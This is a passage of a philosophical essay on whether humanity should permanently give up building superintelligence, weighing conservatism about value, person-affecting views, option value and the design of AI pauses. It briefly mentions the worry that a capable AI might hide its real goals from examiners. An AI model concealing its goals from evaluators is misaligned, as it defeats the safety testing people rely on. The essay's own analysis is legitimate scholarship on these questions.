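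Persistence is also a doubtful measure of value. Klotz defends it as the precondition for every other kind of success, since an extinct species achieves nothing more, but a precondition for success doesn't measure how much success follows. If the value of a species' history is its length multiplied by the average value of a year of it, persistence is only one of two factors. If a year of horseshoe-crab life is worth almost nothing, 450 million of them may be worth less than a single century of human life. Most people would surely choose a million more years as human beings over 400 million as something like crabs.

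Klotz accepts that understanding, beauty and moral reasoning may be valuable whether or not they help a species survive. But he argues that the practical case for advanced AI, that it will solve pressing problems and improve human welfare, is still a claim about survival. This is not generally true, since a cure for migraine would improve millions of lives even if it didn't help our species survive longer. His other reply, that these goods have to outweigh the danger, is much stronger, but it is a comparison of risks and benefits and gives no reason to think the benefits are absent.

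Klotz does not claim that the present level of intelligence is best, nor does he recommend making people less intelligent. Less intelligent people would still inherit today's nuclear weapons. His evidence is also consistent with somewhat more intelligence being safer. Suppose that a species at level 40 cannot build such weapons, a species at 50 can build them but cannot manage them, and a species at 60 can do both. A species at 50 would then have the worst chance of survival, and should want to become either more or less intelligent. We know of only one species that has built nuclear weapons, and it has had them for about eighty years, so Klotz's evidence cannot show whether there is a safer level above ours.

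He does think that a superintelligence would pose the same danger even if its goals matched ours, because any mind powerful enough to remake the world can fail to predict the results of its actions. That may be so, but a superintelligence that caused a catastrophe by accident would not have gone well. His argument therefore raises p, which supports the bad-bet claim, but to support the no-loss claim he would have to show that going well is impossible or worthless.

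### What *Australopithecus* could not foresee

Some people may feel that they need no argument for the present level of intelligence, because nobody can say what superintelligence would add. One answer is Bostrom and Ord's example of an imaginary tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not foresee poetry, because appreciating it takes intelligence they lacked. Bostrom and Ord ask what we might be missing in the same way, and conclude that our uncertainty about the results of enhancement is a strong consideration in its favour.

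Steve Clarke answers that the *Australopithecus* tribe could not have foreseen the harms either, such as slavery, trench warfare and hydrogen bombs. If the unforeseen results of a change are as likely to be worth −100 as +100, they average out at zero, and uncertainty favours neither side. Bostrom and Ord say that uncertainty supports the status quo only if the expected harms exceed the expected benefits. By the same standard, it supports enhancement only if the reverse is true, and the story of the tribe cannot show that, because it lists only the benefits.

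They could reply that intelligence helps creatures recognise and correct harms. Doctors gave up bloodletting, for example, and most countries have outlawed slavery. The reply has some force because it explains why good discoveries might accumulate while bad ones fade. But people have understood the danger of nuclear weapons since 1945 and still have thousands of them. How often intelligent creatures correct their mistakes is an open question, and the tribe's story doesn't help answer it.

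Clarke's answer gives much less support to the no-loss claim. Anyone who compares S with G has already assumed that superintelligence goes well, which rules out the worst of the unforeseen harms but not the unforeseen benefits. Someone who cannot say what those benefits would be may reasonably doubt that they are large, but has no grounds for being confident that there are none.

The story resembles the choice about superintelligence only if the tribe cannot become more intelligent but can bring modern humans into existence as neighbours. Suppose it does so and the humans turn out to be kind. The tribe's members would still be unable to enjoy a novel, but they would have food in a drought, protection from leopards and treatment for broken bones, and fewer of their infants would die. They would lose their place as the cleverest creatures on the savannah, and perhaps some of their say over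 what happens there. A member who thought the tribe would gain nothing would have to value that position more than the infants' lives.

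## Giving extra weight to people and things that already exist

People can want to keep something without thinking it is the best of its kind. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, imagine a family whose old dog, Jessie, has become slow with arthritis. A friend offers them a puppy that would be livelier and better with the children, and they could put Jessie down to make room. Most families would refuse, even if they agreed that the puppy would make a better pet. Someone who would give up superintelligence could take a similar attitude to the present world. They could then answer the reversal test without claiming that the present level of intelligence is a local optimum, a claim that the arguments from evolution, rank and human abilities failed to support.

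### Cohen on keeping what we have

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias toward keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. He calls this attitude conservative, but it has little to do with party politics.

Cohen thinks we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for the amount of value in it. Pugh and colleagues illustrate this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose he had made it from a unique material and could now destroy it to reuse the material for an even more beautiful statue of Eve. On Cohen's view we should refuse, because destroying the *David* would treat it as a mere container for beauty. We can also value a thing because of its relation to us, as a bride may value her wedding dress above a finer one. Cohen also says briefly that we should accept some things as given instead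 of trying to control everything.

The extra weight has limits. A large enough gain can outweigh it, although we should still regret what we lose. Cohen thinks justice always overrides the extra weight.

Cohen also had human enhancement in mind. He would not want genetic engineers to remove all our bad traits, even envy, because they are part of what makes human beings the creatures we cherish. Pugh and colleagues think this argument has an advantage over older bioconservative ones, because Cohen does not have to explain why blind evolution should have produced an especially valuable nature. If we had evolved differently, he would have wanted to preserve that other nature.

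### Can a preference for the status quo be rational?

Nebel uses Cohen's idea to argue that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. He begins with subjective theories of preference, which are common in economics. On these theories nothing is worth wanting in itself, and we can criticise a preference only if it is uninformed, confused or arbitrary.

Lack of information does not explain every case. In many of the experiments, people knew the same facts about each option whichever one was the status quo, so better information might not have changed their answers. A subjectivist could stipulate that ideally rational people ignore which option is the status quo. Nebel replies that this assumes the bias is irrational without giving a reason.

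The charge of arbitrariness seems more promising. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and who would choose hours of agony next Tuesday over five minutes of slight pain on another day. His preference looks arbitrary, but subjectivists have to say why without admitting that pain is worth avoiding on any day. They might say that it relies on an artificial category, as would a desire to collect "grue" emeralds, where "grue" means green if observed before the year 3000 and blue if observed afterwards.

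Nebel gives two reasons why relying on an artificial category does not condemn status quo bias. First, a woman whose greatest aim is to count negatively charged particles relies on a perfectly natural category, yet her aim still seems arbitrary, so the artificiality of a category is not what makes such aims arbitrary. Second, "what exists now" is no more artificial than "what is good for me", which we can rationally care about.

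Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic from the left to the right at no cost, reversing every sign and adjusting every driver's memory. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left. The better explanation for this is that nothing about driving on the left is worth preserving for its own sake, though a subjectivist cannot give that explanation. The arbitrariness of the original choice is a weaker explanation, because whether a practice began by accident or for a reason does not settle whether it is worth keeping today.

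If we accept that some things are worth preserving for their own sake, we can still criticise an attachment to left-hand traffic, but we may have to defend other attachments. Nebel draws on Cohen's principle, which philosophers call conservatism about value. It holds that we have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with things of equal or greater value. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more, but Job still has reason to wish that the first ones had lived. Nebel applies the principle to practices, cultures and institutions as well as to people.

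### How this answers the reversal test

According to Nebel, someone who thinks it would be bad either to raise or to lower human intelligence can say that both changes would degrade or destroy something valuable, such as our existing ways of life. Suppose that each step up the scale of intelligence is worth 1, and that a small change in either direction destroys things whose loss counts for 3. A step up then has a net value of −2 and a step down has a net value of −4. The person rejects both changes, even though higher intelligence would be better if nothing were lost in getting there.

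Nebel's conservative would have the same reason to stay put at any other level, so Bostrom and Ord's argument that peaks are rare has no force against this view. The reason resembles a transition cost, except that the work of rewriting a curriculum ends, whereas the loss of a way of life may be permanent.

Nebel calls this only a "partial" rescue, because the reason might not outweigh the benefits of greater intelligence. If a rise of ten steps destroyed no more than a rise of one, the larger rise would have a net value of +7, and the conservative should accept it. A conservative who still refuses has to argue that larger changes destroy much more.

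Cohen thought that Bostrom and Ord's test did not apply to his view, because they consider only judgements about consequences, and he was not claiming that preservation always has the best consequences. Nebel disagrees. Suppose two strangers are drowning, and you can save them only by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who will then drown. Taking it would save more lives, but Nebel finds it plausible that leaving it with her gives the better outcome overall, partly because you act rightly. In the same way, a world may be better because people in it preserve what they should. If so, relinquishing superintelligence could raise S itself.

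### How strong is the reason?

The answer depends on why existing things deserve extra weight. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, compares three explanations.

Nebel thinks Cohen's own principle is too broad because it covers every existing thing that is valuable for its own sake. We have no reason to preserve a chalk drawing on the pavement for ever, and we would happily exchange a pleasant sensation for a more pleasant one. The principle also seems to favour a replacement over the original once the replacement exists. Suppose All Souls, Cohen's college at Oxford, admitted undergraduates and became a Christian rock label, and its fellows could then undo the changes. Cohen would surely want them to, yet his principle gives them a reason to preserve the college in its new form.

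The philosopher Samuel Scheffler bases the reason to preserve things that already exist on our attitudes. Valuing something partly means being attached to it, and we cannot be attached to a replacement that does not exist yet. Nebel thinks this is too narrow, since we should also protect a wilderness that nobody has ever seen.

Nebel himself suggests that some things are worth caring about for their own sake, and that we should preserve them when survival is good for them. If we replace a three-gram object with another three-gram object, no mass is lost. But if one person dies and an equally happy person is born, the first person has still suffered a loss, and the second person's happiness does not compensate her for it. This gives us a very strong reason to preserve people, but perhaps a much weaker one, or none, to preserve an average level of intelligence, because it is hard to see how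 anything could be good or bad for an average.

Other philosophers have tried to isolate the reason from everything that usually accompanies it. In *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), O'Brien argues that Cohen's examples do not settle the matter, because people who reject his principle can make the same judgements about them. O'Brien proposes a cleaner case, Mirrored Histories. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed until something destroys it at a certain moment. In the other, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. O'Brien thinks people who share Cohen's attitude will judge the case in a way that supports Cohen's principle over many rival views.

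Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, doubts that such a judgement could explain much of our everyday conservatism. Cohen said that everyone sane is conservative to some degree, but a person who saw no difference between the two histories would hardly seem insane. Quigley traces the ordinary feeling to attachment. We grow familiar with the things we live among, and it hurts to lose them. The hurt, which usually fades with time, gives us a reason to avoid the loss. We can even become attached to things that have never existed, such as a dream house we have spent years designing.

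Pugh and colleagues also think shared history matters more than existence alone. If Michelangelo had finished his *Eve* this morning and wanted to destroy it to make something better, we would object much less than if he wanted to destroy the *David*, which people have admired for centuries.

The story of the poisoned water supply offers a rough check. When the poison is about to vanish, hardly anyone would want to stay at 100 to preserve the way of life people have built around that level. Any reason to preserve it seems too weak to outweigh a gain of five points. But the gain in the story arrives gradually as people's brains heal, and a sudden change might provoke more regret.

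### Is this only the bias made into a principle?

An opponent could say that Cohen mistook a common prejudice for a moral truth. Nebel agrees with Pugh and colleagues that Cohen's principle reflects status quo bias, but denies that this makes it irrational. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, rejects the principle, but reports that the philosopher Richard Chappell called it the best objection to utilitarianism he had ever come across. Quigley states the worry most sharply, suggesting that if our reluctance to replace things is a fact of human psychology, and it stops us from doing as much good as we could, perhaps we should try to outgrow it.

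Quigley replies that we are better off with the habit, in moderation. Someone who was always ready to exchange a spouse for a slightly better one would miss much of what makes marriage good. People who treat everything as open to improvement are unlikely ever to be content, even if most of their improvements succeed. The benefit comes largely from not making the comparisons, so we cannot get it by calculating in each case whether contentment is worth more than the upgrade.

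This defends the habit well, but it does much less to support the no-loss claim. Nebel discusses Martha Nussbaum's example of a short child who longs to be the world's best basketball player. It may be good for the child to stop wanting this, but that does not show that another career would be as good for the child as being the world's best player. Similarly, people might be happier if they stopped wishing for superintelligence, and G might still be far greater than S. H.F.'s question, why people cannot accept the human condition as it was, faces the same difficulty, because acceptance may be good for us even if what we accept is not the best available.

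Quigley also says we should not pass up very large improvements. Giving extra weight to what already exists suits choices about spouses, houses and careers, which people would otherwise keep reconsidering. A decision about superintelligence may come only once, so it seems worth comparing what we have with what could replace it.

Nebel has a more speculative defence, based on arguments by the philosopher Larry Temkin. Two years of excruciating torture in a very long life seem better than four years of slightly milder torture, which seem better than eight years of torture milder still. After enough steps, the result is a life with one extra mosquito bite a month, which should be the worst of all but is obviously better than the torture. If each judgement is right, "better than" can run in a circle, and there may be no overall ranking of the options. Nebel suggests that we might then compare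 each option with the status quo instead. Even if he is right, this makes the status quo the standard of comparison without giving it extra weight. Someone who thought a future with superintelligence would be better than the status quo would still have reason to choose it.

### Would superintelligence replace what exists or add to it?

If Michelangelo had enough material for both statues, people who love the *David* would have no reason to stop him from making the *Eve*. Cohen's principle counts against superintelligence only if building it would destroy or degrade something valuable. When we speak of G, we assume that superintelligence goes well, so presumably people survive, along with their friendships, their music and most of their institutions, and new minds would join them without replacing anyone.

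However, one tradition might not survive. Human beings have always made the discoveries and decisions that shape their common future. A superintelligence might be better at both, and if people let it take over, that tradition would end. Conservatives can regret this even if they admit that the replacement is an improvement, and I think this is their best argument. How much of the tradition ended would depend on how people used the machines. They would keep more of it if they consulted a superintelligence about medicine than if they asked it to govern them.

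Refusing to build superintelligence would not preserve everything either, because without a great advance in medicine, everybody now alive will be dead in little more than a century. Pugh and colleagues describe Edward, a man whose father died at 72 regretting things he had not done. Edward takes a drug that gives him thirty more years and stops him from ageing. They argue that Cohen's principle supports taking the drug, because it conserves a valuable person who already exists. If superintelligence could do the same for billions of people, a conservative would have a reason to build it. That reason might well be stronger than the reason to keep research in human hands, since people are the clearest example of something worth preserving for its own sake.

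Conservatives can also care about how a change happens. All Souls has installed plumbing and electricity without ceasing to be the same college, but a glass tower in the middle of the main quad would spoil it, however beautiful the tower was. Pugh and colleagues call a change "organic" if it respects a thing's history and continues its form and function. They suggest some radical changes cannot be organic if they happen quickly. A conservative therefore has reason to want superintelligence to arrive slowly and fit in with existing institutions. This supports delay or careful design, but not permanent refusal.

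### If superintelligence already existed

Suppose people have lived happily alongside a superintelligence for two hundred years. They have institutions, friendships and works of art that depend on it, and somebody proposes to dismantle it and return to a world like ours. Cohen's principle gives them a reason to refuse. Conservatives in their world would oppose dismantling the superintelligence for the same reason that conservatives in ours would oppose building one.

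Nebel explains why this need not be inconsistent. Someone may prefer *x* to *y* while *x* exists, and *y* to *x* while *y* exists, without ever holding both preferences at once. But the no-loss claim is that S is at least as great as G, whichever of the two worlds we live in. Cohen's principle cannot establish that, because the people with the superintelligence could use the same reasoning to argue for the opposite.

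People's preferences would probably not change immediately. On Quigley's account, those who remembered the old world would stay attached to it for a time and would have some reason to restore it if they could. Their grandchildren, who had grown up with superintelligence, would have little or no reason to do so.

### A loss worth bearing

Cohen's principle applies even when the replacement would be more valuable. Someone who uses it to reject superintelligence can therefore accept that G is greater than S and say that the difference is a loss worth bearing. Nebel holds that rightly preserving things makes the outcome better, so the extra weight could close a small gap between S and G.

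As an illustration, Quigley says a moderate conservative might count familiar things as 1.2 times as valuable as they really are, and regards a multiplier of 3 as extreme and indefensible. Suppose that S is 1, G is 10 and D is 0, as before, and that the multiplier applies to the whole of S.

| Multiplier | S after weighting | Break-even chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 90 per cent |
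| 1.2 | 1.2 | 88 per cent |
| 3 | 3 | 70 per cent |

Even the extreme multiplier leaves S far below G. It would be enough if G were only 2, and the moderate one if G were less than 1.2. The table is also too generous to the conservative case, because most of S comes from future things that do not exist yet and that nobody is attached to, and because existing things that survive the arrival of superintelligence deserve the same bonus in G. Conservatism about value could therefore change the result of a close comparison, but it supports the no-loss claim only if superintelligence would add very little.

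### Beings who are never created

A person-affecting view can reduce G much more. On this view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, usually those who exist now or who will exist whatever we decide. If nobody creates a galaxy of happy digital minds, no such minds exist to be worse off. Nebel relies on similar reasoning when he says that coming into existence cannot be better for a person than never existing. Anyone who holds a person-affecting view and expects most of G's value to lie in new beings would have to remove that value from G.

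Bostrom and Ord discuss the person-affecting view as a possible objection to creating more intelligent children, and respond with a reversal. Almost everyone agrees that selecting embryos with genetic disorders that cause severe mental disability would be a bad idea. Somebody with a person-affecting view can explain this by accepting some other moral consideration, or by saying that the choice would be bad for people who already exist. Bostrom and Ord then ask why the same explanation would not favour selecting for higher intelligence, since a more capable younger generation would benefit people alive today.

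The argument from embryos is hard to apply to machines. Parents who select an embryo will have one child or another, whereas the builders of a superintelligence are deciding whether to add a new kind of being to the world at all. We can think that any mind we create should be capable and still see no reason to create one.

The argument from benefits does carry over, because a person-affecting view gives full weight to any cures and care a superintelligence could offer people alive today. Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence is largely a calculation of what these people stand to gain and lose. To defend the no-loss claim on this view, we would have to show that they stand to gain nothing on balance. That might be true if superintelligence were certain to arrive only after they had all died, but companies are trying to build it within the lifetimes of people alive today.

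Bostrom and Ord concede that radical enhancement might turn a person into somebody else, which matters more on this view. If we have no reason to create extra happy strangers, we may also have no reason to turn ourselves into radically different people, even if those people would have better lives. Bostrom and Ord say that the double reversal test already takes person-affecting concerns into account, and this seems right for small changes. The people who gain five points when the poison disappears are the same people who drank the water, but we could not say this so confidently if they gained five hundred. But a separate machine would leave its builders as they are, so the concession matters only if people later remade their own minds to keep up with it. A person-affecting view might then not count the good lives of the transformed people as a benefit to anyone now alive.

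The same view also shrinks S, because nearly all the people who would live in the ten thousand more years of ordinary human life that H.F. hopes for have yet to be born. Who is born depends on who meets whom and when, and a change as large as superintelligence would soon alter countless meetings. Almost everyone born a century from now would therefore exist in only one of the two futures, and on a strict person-affecting view neither future could be better or worse for them.

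Suppose that people alive today account for 0.1 of the 1 in S and 0.3 of the 10 in G. If only those people count, both totals fall steeply, but G is still three times as large as S. The view also undermines H.F.'s belief that extinction is uniquely tragic, because it implies that extinction would be terrible for the people it killed but no loss to the later generations who would never be born.

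## The argument from irreversibility

People can also prefer the present world because they could still leave it later. Anyone who declines to build superintelligence today can build it next year, whereas nobody may be able to get rid of a superintelligence that already exists. The argument runs as follows:

1. Once somebody builds a superintelligence, nobody can undo it.
2. People who decline to build one can change their minds later.
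3. When we don't know which of two choices is better, we should make the one we can undo.
4. We should therefore decline to build superintelligence.

The argument doesn't require the claim that the present level of intelligence is the best one. It also sounds like common sense, since people often rent in a new city before they buy a house there. But renters expect to learn something about the city, and most mean to decide eventually. The third premise is much weaker without those two expectations, and the second is only partly true.

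### The forest and the farm

Economists worked out when it is worth keeping a choice open by studying decisions about wilderness. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper, considered land that a government could develop but never restore.

Suppose a government can turn a forest into farmland worth 60. The forest is worth 100 if scientists discover a valuable drug in its plants and 10 if they don't, and the two are equally likely. The forest is worth 55 on average, so a government that has to choose today should clear it. If it waits until the scientists have finished, it can keep the forest when they find the drug (100) and clear it when they don't (60). That is worth 80 on average, minus the crops it loses in the meantime. The extra 20 compared with clearing today is the option value of waiting.

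Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains why this value can never be negative. A government that waits can pick the better option once it knows the facts, so its average result (here the average of 100 and 60) is at least as great as the better of the two averages it could get by choosing now (here the larger of 55 and 60). This holds even if the government doesn't mind taking risks. But Fisher stresses that postponing the decision has value only because the government learns something by waiting.

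According to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, option value makes it harder to justify either clearing the forest at once or promising to preserve it for ever. As long as farmland might turn out to be worth more, waiting is better than making that promise, because a government that waits can still preserve the forest later.

### The same calculation for superintelligence

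Suppose the status quo (S) is worth 10, success (G) is worth 100 and disaster (D) is worth 0, and building has a 20 per cent chance of disaster. Building now is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, and never building is worth 10. Now suppose people can wait, without losing any value, until they know for certain whether building would end in disaster. They would then build only if it was safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82.

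Waiting beats building now by only 2, because people who wait avoid the disaster but get a future without superintelligence, which is worth only 10 in this example. Irreversibility accounts for the whole difference. If people could build superintelligence and undo it the moment it went wrong, building now would also be worth 82. We shouldn't count irreversibility twice, though. D is so low partly because a disaster would be permanent, so someone who has already given extinction its full weight can't add a further penalty for its being irreversible.

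Now suppose there is a probability *r* that the halt becomes permanent. Waiting is then worth 82 − 72*r*, because people who can never build get 10 instead of 82. It beats building now only if *r* is below 2/72, or about 2.8 per cent. In general, with D at 0, waiting wins when

*p*S > *r*(1 − *p*)(G − S).

The left side is the loss people avoid by waiting if superintelligence would have been a disaster, and the right side is the loss they suffer if it would have gone well and they can no longer build it.

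| Chance of disaster | Build now | Never build | Wait for certainty | Waiting beats building now if *r* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 80 | 10 | 82 | 2.8 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 | 10 | 55 | 11 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 5 | 10 | 14.5 | No limit |

The limit on *r* also depends on the other values. At a 20 per cent chance of disaster, it rises to 25 per cent if S is 50. If S stays at 10 but D is −90, perhaps because the disaster involves great suffering, the limit rises to about 28 per cent.

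### When waiting costs something or teaches little

The example assumes that waiting causes no losses. At a 20 per cent chance of disaster, waiting gains at most 2, so a delay that loses more than 2 is a mistake even if the halt is sure to end.

It also assumes that people learn the truth. Suppose they instead get a safety test that is right 95 per cent of the time. After a warning, there is still about a 17 per cent chance that the system is safe, because safe systems are four times as common as dangerous ones in this example and some of them fail the test. Building is then worth about 17, which is more than 10, so they should build despite the warning. The test would have to be right more than about 97 per cent of the time to be useful, because below that people should build whatever the result. Anyone who finds it reckless to build after such a warning probably thinks that S is more than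 a tenth of G, or that D is far below zero.

Real tests may be cruder than that. In a paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom models tests that can show whether a system is obviously terrible but usually can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. He adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision in response to the results.

The example also understates the value of waiting, because people can use the time to make superintelligence safer as well as to find out how dangerous it is. If research during the halt cut the chance of disaster from 20 to 10 per cent, and people then learned the truth, waiting would be worth 91 and the limit on *r* would rise to about 14 per cent. Most people in the not-yet camp expect some reduction in risk of this kind.

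Bostrom favours a short pause once developers have the real system in front of them, because he expects safety research to go fastest then. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty for a long halt, object to waiting until that point. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so developers who intend to stop just in time may stop too late. Once a dangerous system existed, governments would have to control everyone who ran it, as well as those who trained new ones.

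### Option value counts against "never"

If nothing is lost by waiting, it is better than never building in every row of the table, however likely the halt is to become permanent. At worst, people who wait end up with S, which is what people who give up superintelligence for good choose. Waiting is worth S + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)(G − S), which is greater than S unless G is no greater than S, disaster is certain, or the halt is certain to be permanent.

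The argument from irreversibility therefore supports the not-yet claim and counts against relinquishing superintelligence. It does not support the no-loss claim. Someone who thinks S is at least as great as G has no reason to keep the choice open, because doing so could not lead to anything worth waiting for.

Supporters of a permanent ban can answer that an option is valuable only to people who will use it well. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he didn't trust himself to hear the Sirens and sail on. Suppose the chance of disaster is 95 per cent, and governments might build a dangerous system even after waiting, because they misread the evidence or gave in to the companies. If they would build a dangerous system more than about 47 per cent of the time, waiting is worth less than the 10 that a permanent ban is worth.

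This is a good argument for people who think that superintelligence would almost certainly end in disaster and that later governments can't be trusted with the choice. It fails if the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, because a permanent ban would then be worse than leaving the choice to later governments, even if they always chose to build. Its supporters also have to accept that governments reckless enough to build a dangerous system after years of study might repeal a supposedly permanent ban.

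### Can people change their minds later?

Reversibility is a matter of degree, according to the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*. It depends on how far the effects of a decision would fade by themselves and how far people could undo them if they tried. A parliament could quickly repeal a ban on superintelligence, but it might never choose to, and some effects of the ban would remain even if it did.

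Temporary halts have ended in different ways. In 1974 biologists suspended some recombinant DNA experiments, and the next year they agreed to resume most of them under safety rules. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, the German government shut its oldest nuclear reactors for three months. Those reactors never reopened, and the country closed its last ones in 2023. Many Germans had wanted to abandon nuclear power long before the accident, so the moratorium was only part of the cause of the phase-out.

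Critics of a pause expect a halt to AI to be hard to reverse, as Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors has been. A capable system might hide its real goals from its examiners, so governments that insisted on proof of safety could wait forever. If chips and algorithms improved during the halt, lifting it would allow a sudden jump in what AI systems could do. The longer the halt lasted, the larger the jump would be and the more frightening the decision to lift it.

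Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could become permanent. He compares the decision to end one to getting into cold water. A swimmer resolves to go in, reaches the edge, thinks "not today", and does the same the next day. Governments could behave like this even if nobody in them was weak-willed. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may always prefer to wait a few decades, and so may their successors.

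He thinks competition would probably prevent such endless delay, so the danger is greatest when no competitors remain. If a leading company pauses alone, its pause ends when a rival catches up. A strict worldwide ban would leave no rival and no country where development could continue. Governments therefore face a trade-off, because the measures that stop people from cheating on a halt also remove the pressure to end it.

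A halt would be literally permanent only if every future government maintained it, which seems unlikely. But a halt of 150 years would be permanent for everyone alive today. The right value of *r* therefore depends partly on whose future we consider.

### What a repeal would not undo

Enforcing a long halt would take powers that governments might keep. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies help find the world's AI chips, partly by tracing supply chains and watching electricity use. The coalition could impose sanctions on countries that broke the rules and, if those failed, disrupt their projects. Enforcement would also get harder as better algorithms let people train capable systems on fewer chips. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly to avoid monitoring home computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

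Bostrom lists a drift toward totalitarianism among the ways a halt could go wrong. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse their measures but think the race to build superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom, since it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They suggest limiting the risk of abuse through international control, narrow powers and transparency. This is a strong reply to anyone who would rather race, but a government could still lift the ban and keep the surveillance.

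Deaths are the clearest irreversible loss from waiting. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. If superintelligence would have saved even a tenth of those who die during a ten-year ban, about 62 million people would have died because of the ban, and repealing it later would not bring them back. The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy. Governments that act early may spend money they can't recover, but if they wait for better evidence, the warming in the meantime may be irreversible too.

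Even so, people could later correct a mistaken halt, whereas a disaster that killed everyone would end any chance of doing better. This is a good reason to be more careful about building superintelligence than about waiting, but not a reason to treat waiting as harmless.

### The walker who never learns about snakes

A cautious person may also lose the chance to discover that the caution was unnecessary. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, imagines someone walking back to camp who sees the grass moving. Crossing the grass is quick, but it may hide a snake whose bite is painful though not deadly. The detour is safe but slow. The walker faces this choice repeatedly, doesn't know how often there is a snake, and can find out only by crossing.

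De Lara proves that a walker who makes the best possible choice each time will change habits at most once. Some walkers always cross. Others take the detour, either from the start or after a bite, and never cross again. They learn nothing about the snakes while taking the detour, so their estimate of the danger stays the same and the detour remains their best choice.

Suppose snakes are in fact rare enough for crossing to be worth the risk. Walkers who underestimate the danger keep crossing and are gradually corrected by experience, but those who overestimate it may stop and never find out they were wrong. De Lara therefore concludes that, in this case, everyone who has stopped overestimates the danger. He suggests that the countries that gave up nuclear power after the 2011 accident may have behaved this way.

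The walkers on the detour made the best choice on the evidence they had. In the same way, a society might give up superintelligence through a series of sensible decisions, be wrong about the danger, and have no way of noticing.

The comparison is imperfect, because the walker survives every bite and can cross many times. If the first superintelligence might kill everyone, nobody can learn how dangerous it is by repeated trials. People would also learn something during a halt, because even Scher and colleagues would let them keep using existing AI systems. But Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn most from the systems that a ban would prevent. The more research a halt rules out, the more its supporters resemble the walker on the detour. They can avoid this by funding safety research that doesn't require stronger systems.

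### Keeping a halt temporary

Legislators can reduce *r* with a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a fixed date unless they renew it. If they do nothing, the halt then ends instead of continuing. Bostrom mentions a limited agreement in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle. Legislators might still renew the halt out of habit, but they would have to defend it each time.

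Whether a halt should have a sunset clause depends on how likely disaster is. If the chance is 20 per cent, a halt that expires before anybody has learned anything is worth 80, which is 2 less than a perfect wait, while a halt that never ends is worth 72 less than a perfect wait. If the chance is 95 per cent, the early expiry falls short of a perfect wait by 9.5 and the endless halt by 4.5. People who think disaster is unlikely should therefore want a fixed end date, while those who think it very likely should want the halt to last until somebody has a good reason to lift it.

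Scher and colleagues, who are pessimists, prefer to end a halt when certain conditions are met rather than on a set date. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk a great deal but might not be enough, and that leaders who had agreed to a long halt could still shorten it. Before lifting it, governments might require that alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, that experts agree their methods would work on a superintelligence, and that a cautious project under worldwide monitoring be ready to build one. They might also demand solutions to unemployment, the concentration of power and the risk of war.

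Each of these conditions would make superintelligence safer but also make the halt more likely to become permanent. Some are so vague that opponents could always deny that anyone had met them. Bostrom raises a similar problem with rules that would allow a system once it met safety standards. He thinks such rules might be better than a ban in theory, but that the standards could be hard to write precisely enough. Governments could reduce the problem by deciding in advance what evidence they would accept and who would judge it, and by requiring the judges to publish a verdict on fixed dates.

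### Reversing the argument

Critics of enhancement could consistently refuse both to raise and to lower human intelligence while they learned more, if neither change could be undone and they didn't know which would be better. They would pass the reversal test without claiming that the present level is a local optimum.

Most people would refuse a pill that made everybody slightly less intelligent, even if it wore off after a week, so irreversibility can't be their objection to lowering intelligence. We can test whether it is their objection to raising intelligence by offering them a pill that makes everybody slightly more intelligent for a week. If irreversibility is their only objection, they should be willing to try it.

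People also accept irreversible changes when they are confident that the results are good. The eradication of smallpox was meant to be permanent, and people did not see that as a reason to let the disease keep spreading. Irreversibility is a reason to hesitate only while we are unsure and might learn more.

Machines differ from brains because making AI stronger is harder to reverse than making it weaker. Engineers could withdraw today's strongest AI systems, store them and bring them back later, but they might have no way to withdraw a superintelligence. Opponents can therefore consistently reject stronger AI because it might be irreversible and weaker AI for another reason, such as the loss of useful tools.

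We can still ask people who argue from irreversibility whether they would want superintelligence if it came with a switch that could always restore things to how they were. If they say yes, their objection is to the risk of being unable to go back, and they should want to know what evidence would make building it safe enough. Those who say no have some other objection that doesn't depend on irreversibility.

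## The argument from unequal risks

People who think that superintelligence would be wonderful if it went well can still want nobody to build it, because they think humanity has more to lose than to gain. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. If superintelligence goes well, life will be better than it would have been without it.
2. If it goes badly, everyone may die.
3. The possible loss, weighted by its probability, is greater than the possible gain, weighted by its probability.
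4. Nobody should therefore ever build it.

This is the bad-bet claim set out as an argument. The gain from success is G − S and the loss from disaster is S − D. If the chance of disaster is p, the third premise is that p(S − D) is greater than (1 − p)(G − S), which is true whenever

p > (G − S)/(G − D).

With S at 1, G at 10 and D at 0, this gives the same 90 per cent as before. If S is 8, the loss is four times the gain and the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Building would still be worthwhile at a 10 per cent chance of disaster, so showing that the loss is larger than the gain isn't enough to rule it out. A worse disaster also lowers the threshold, to 45 per cent if S is 1 and D is −10.

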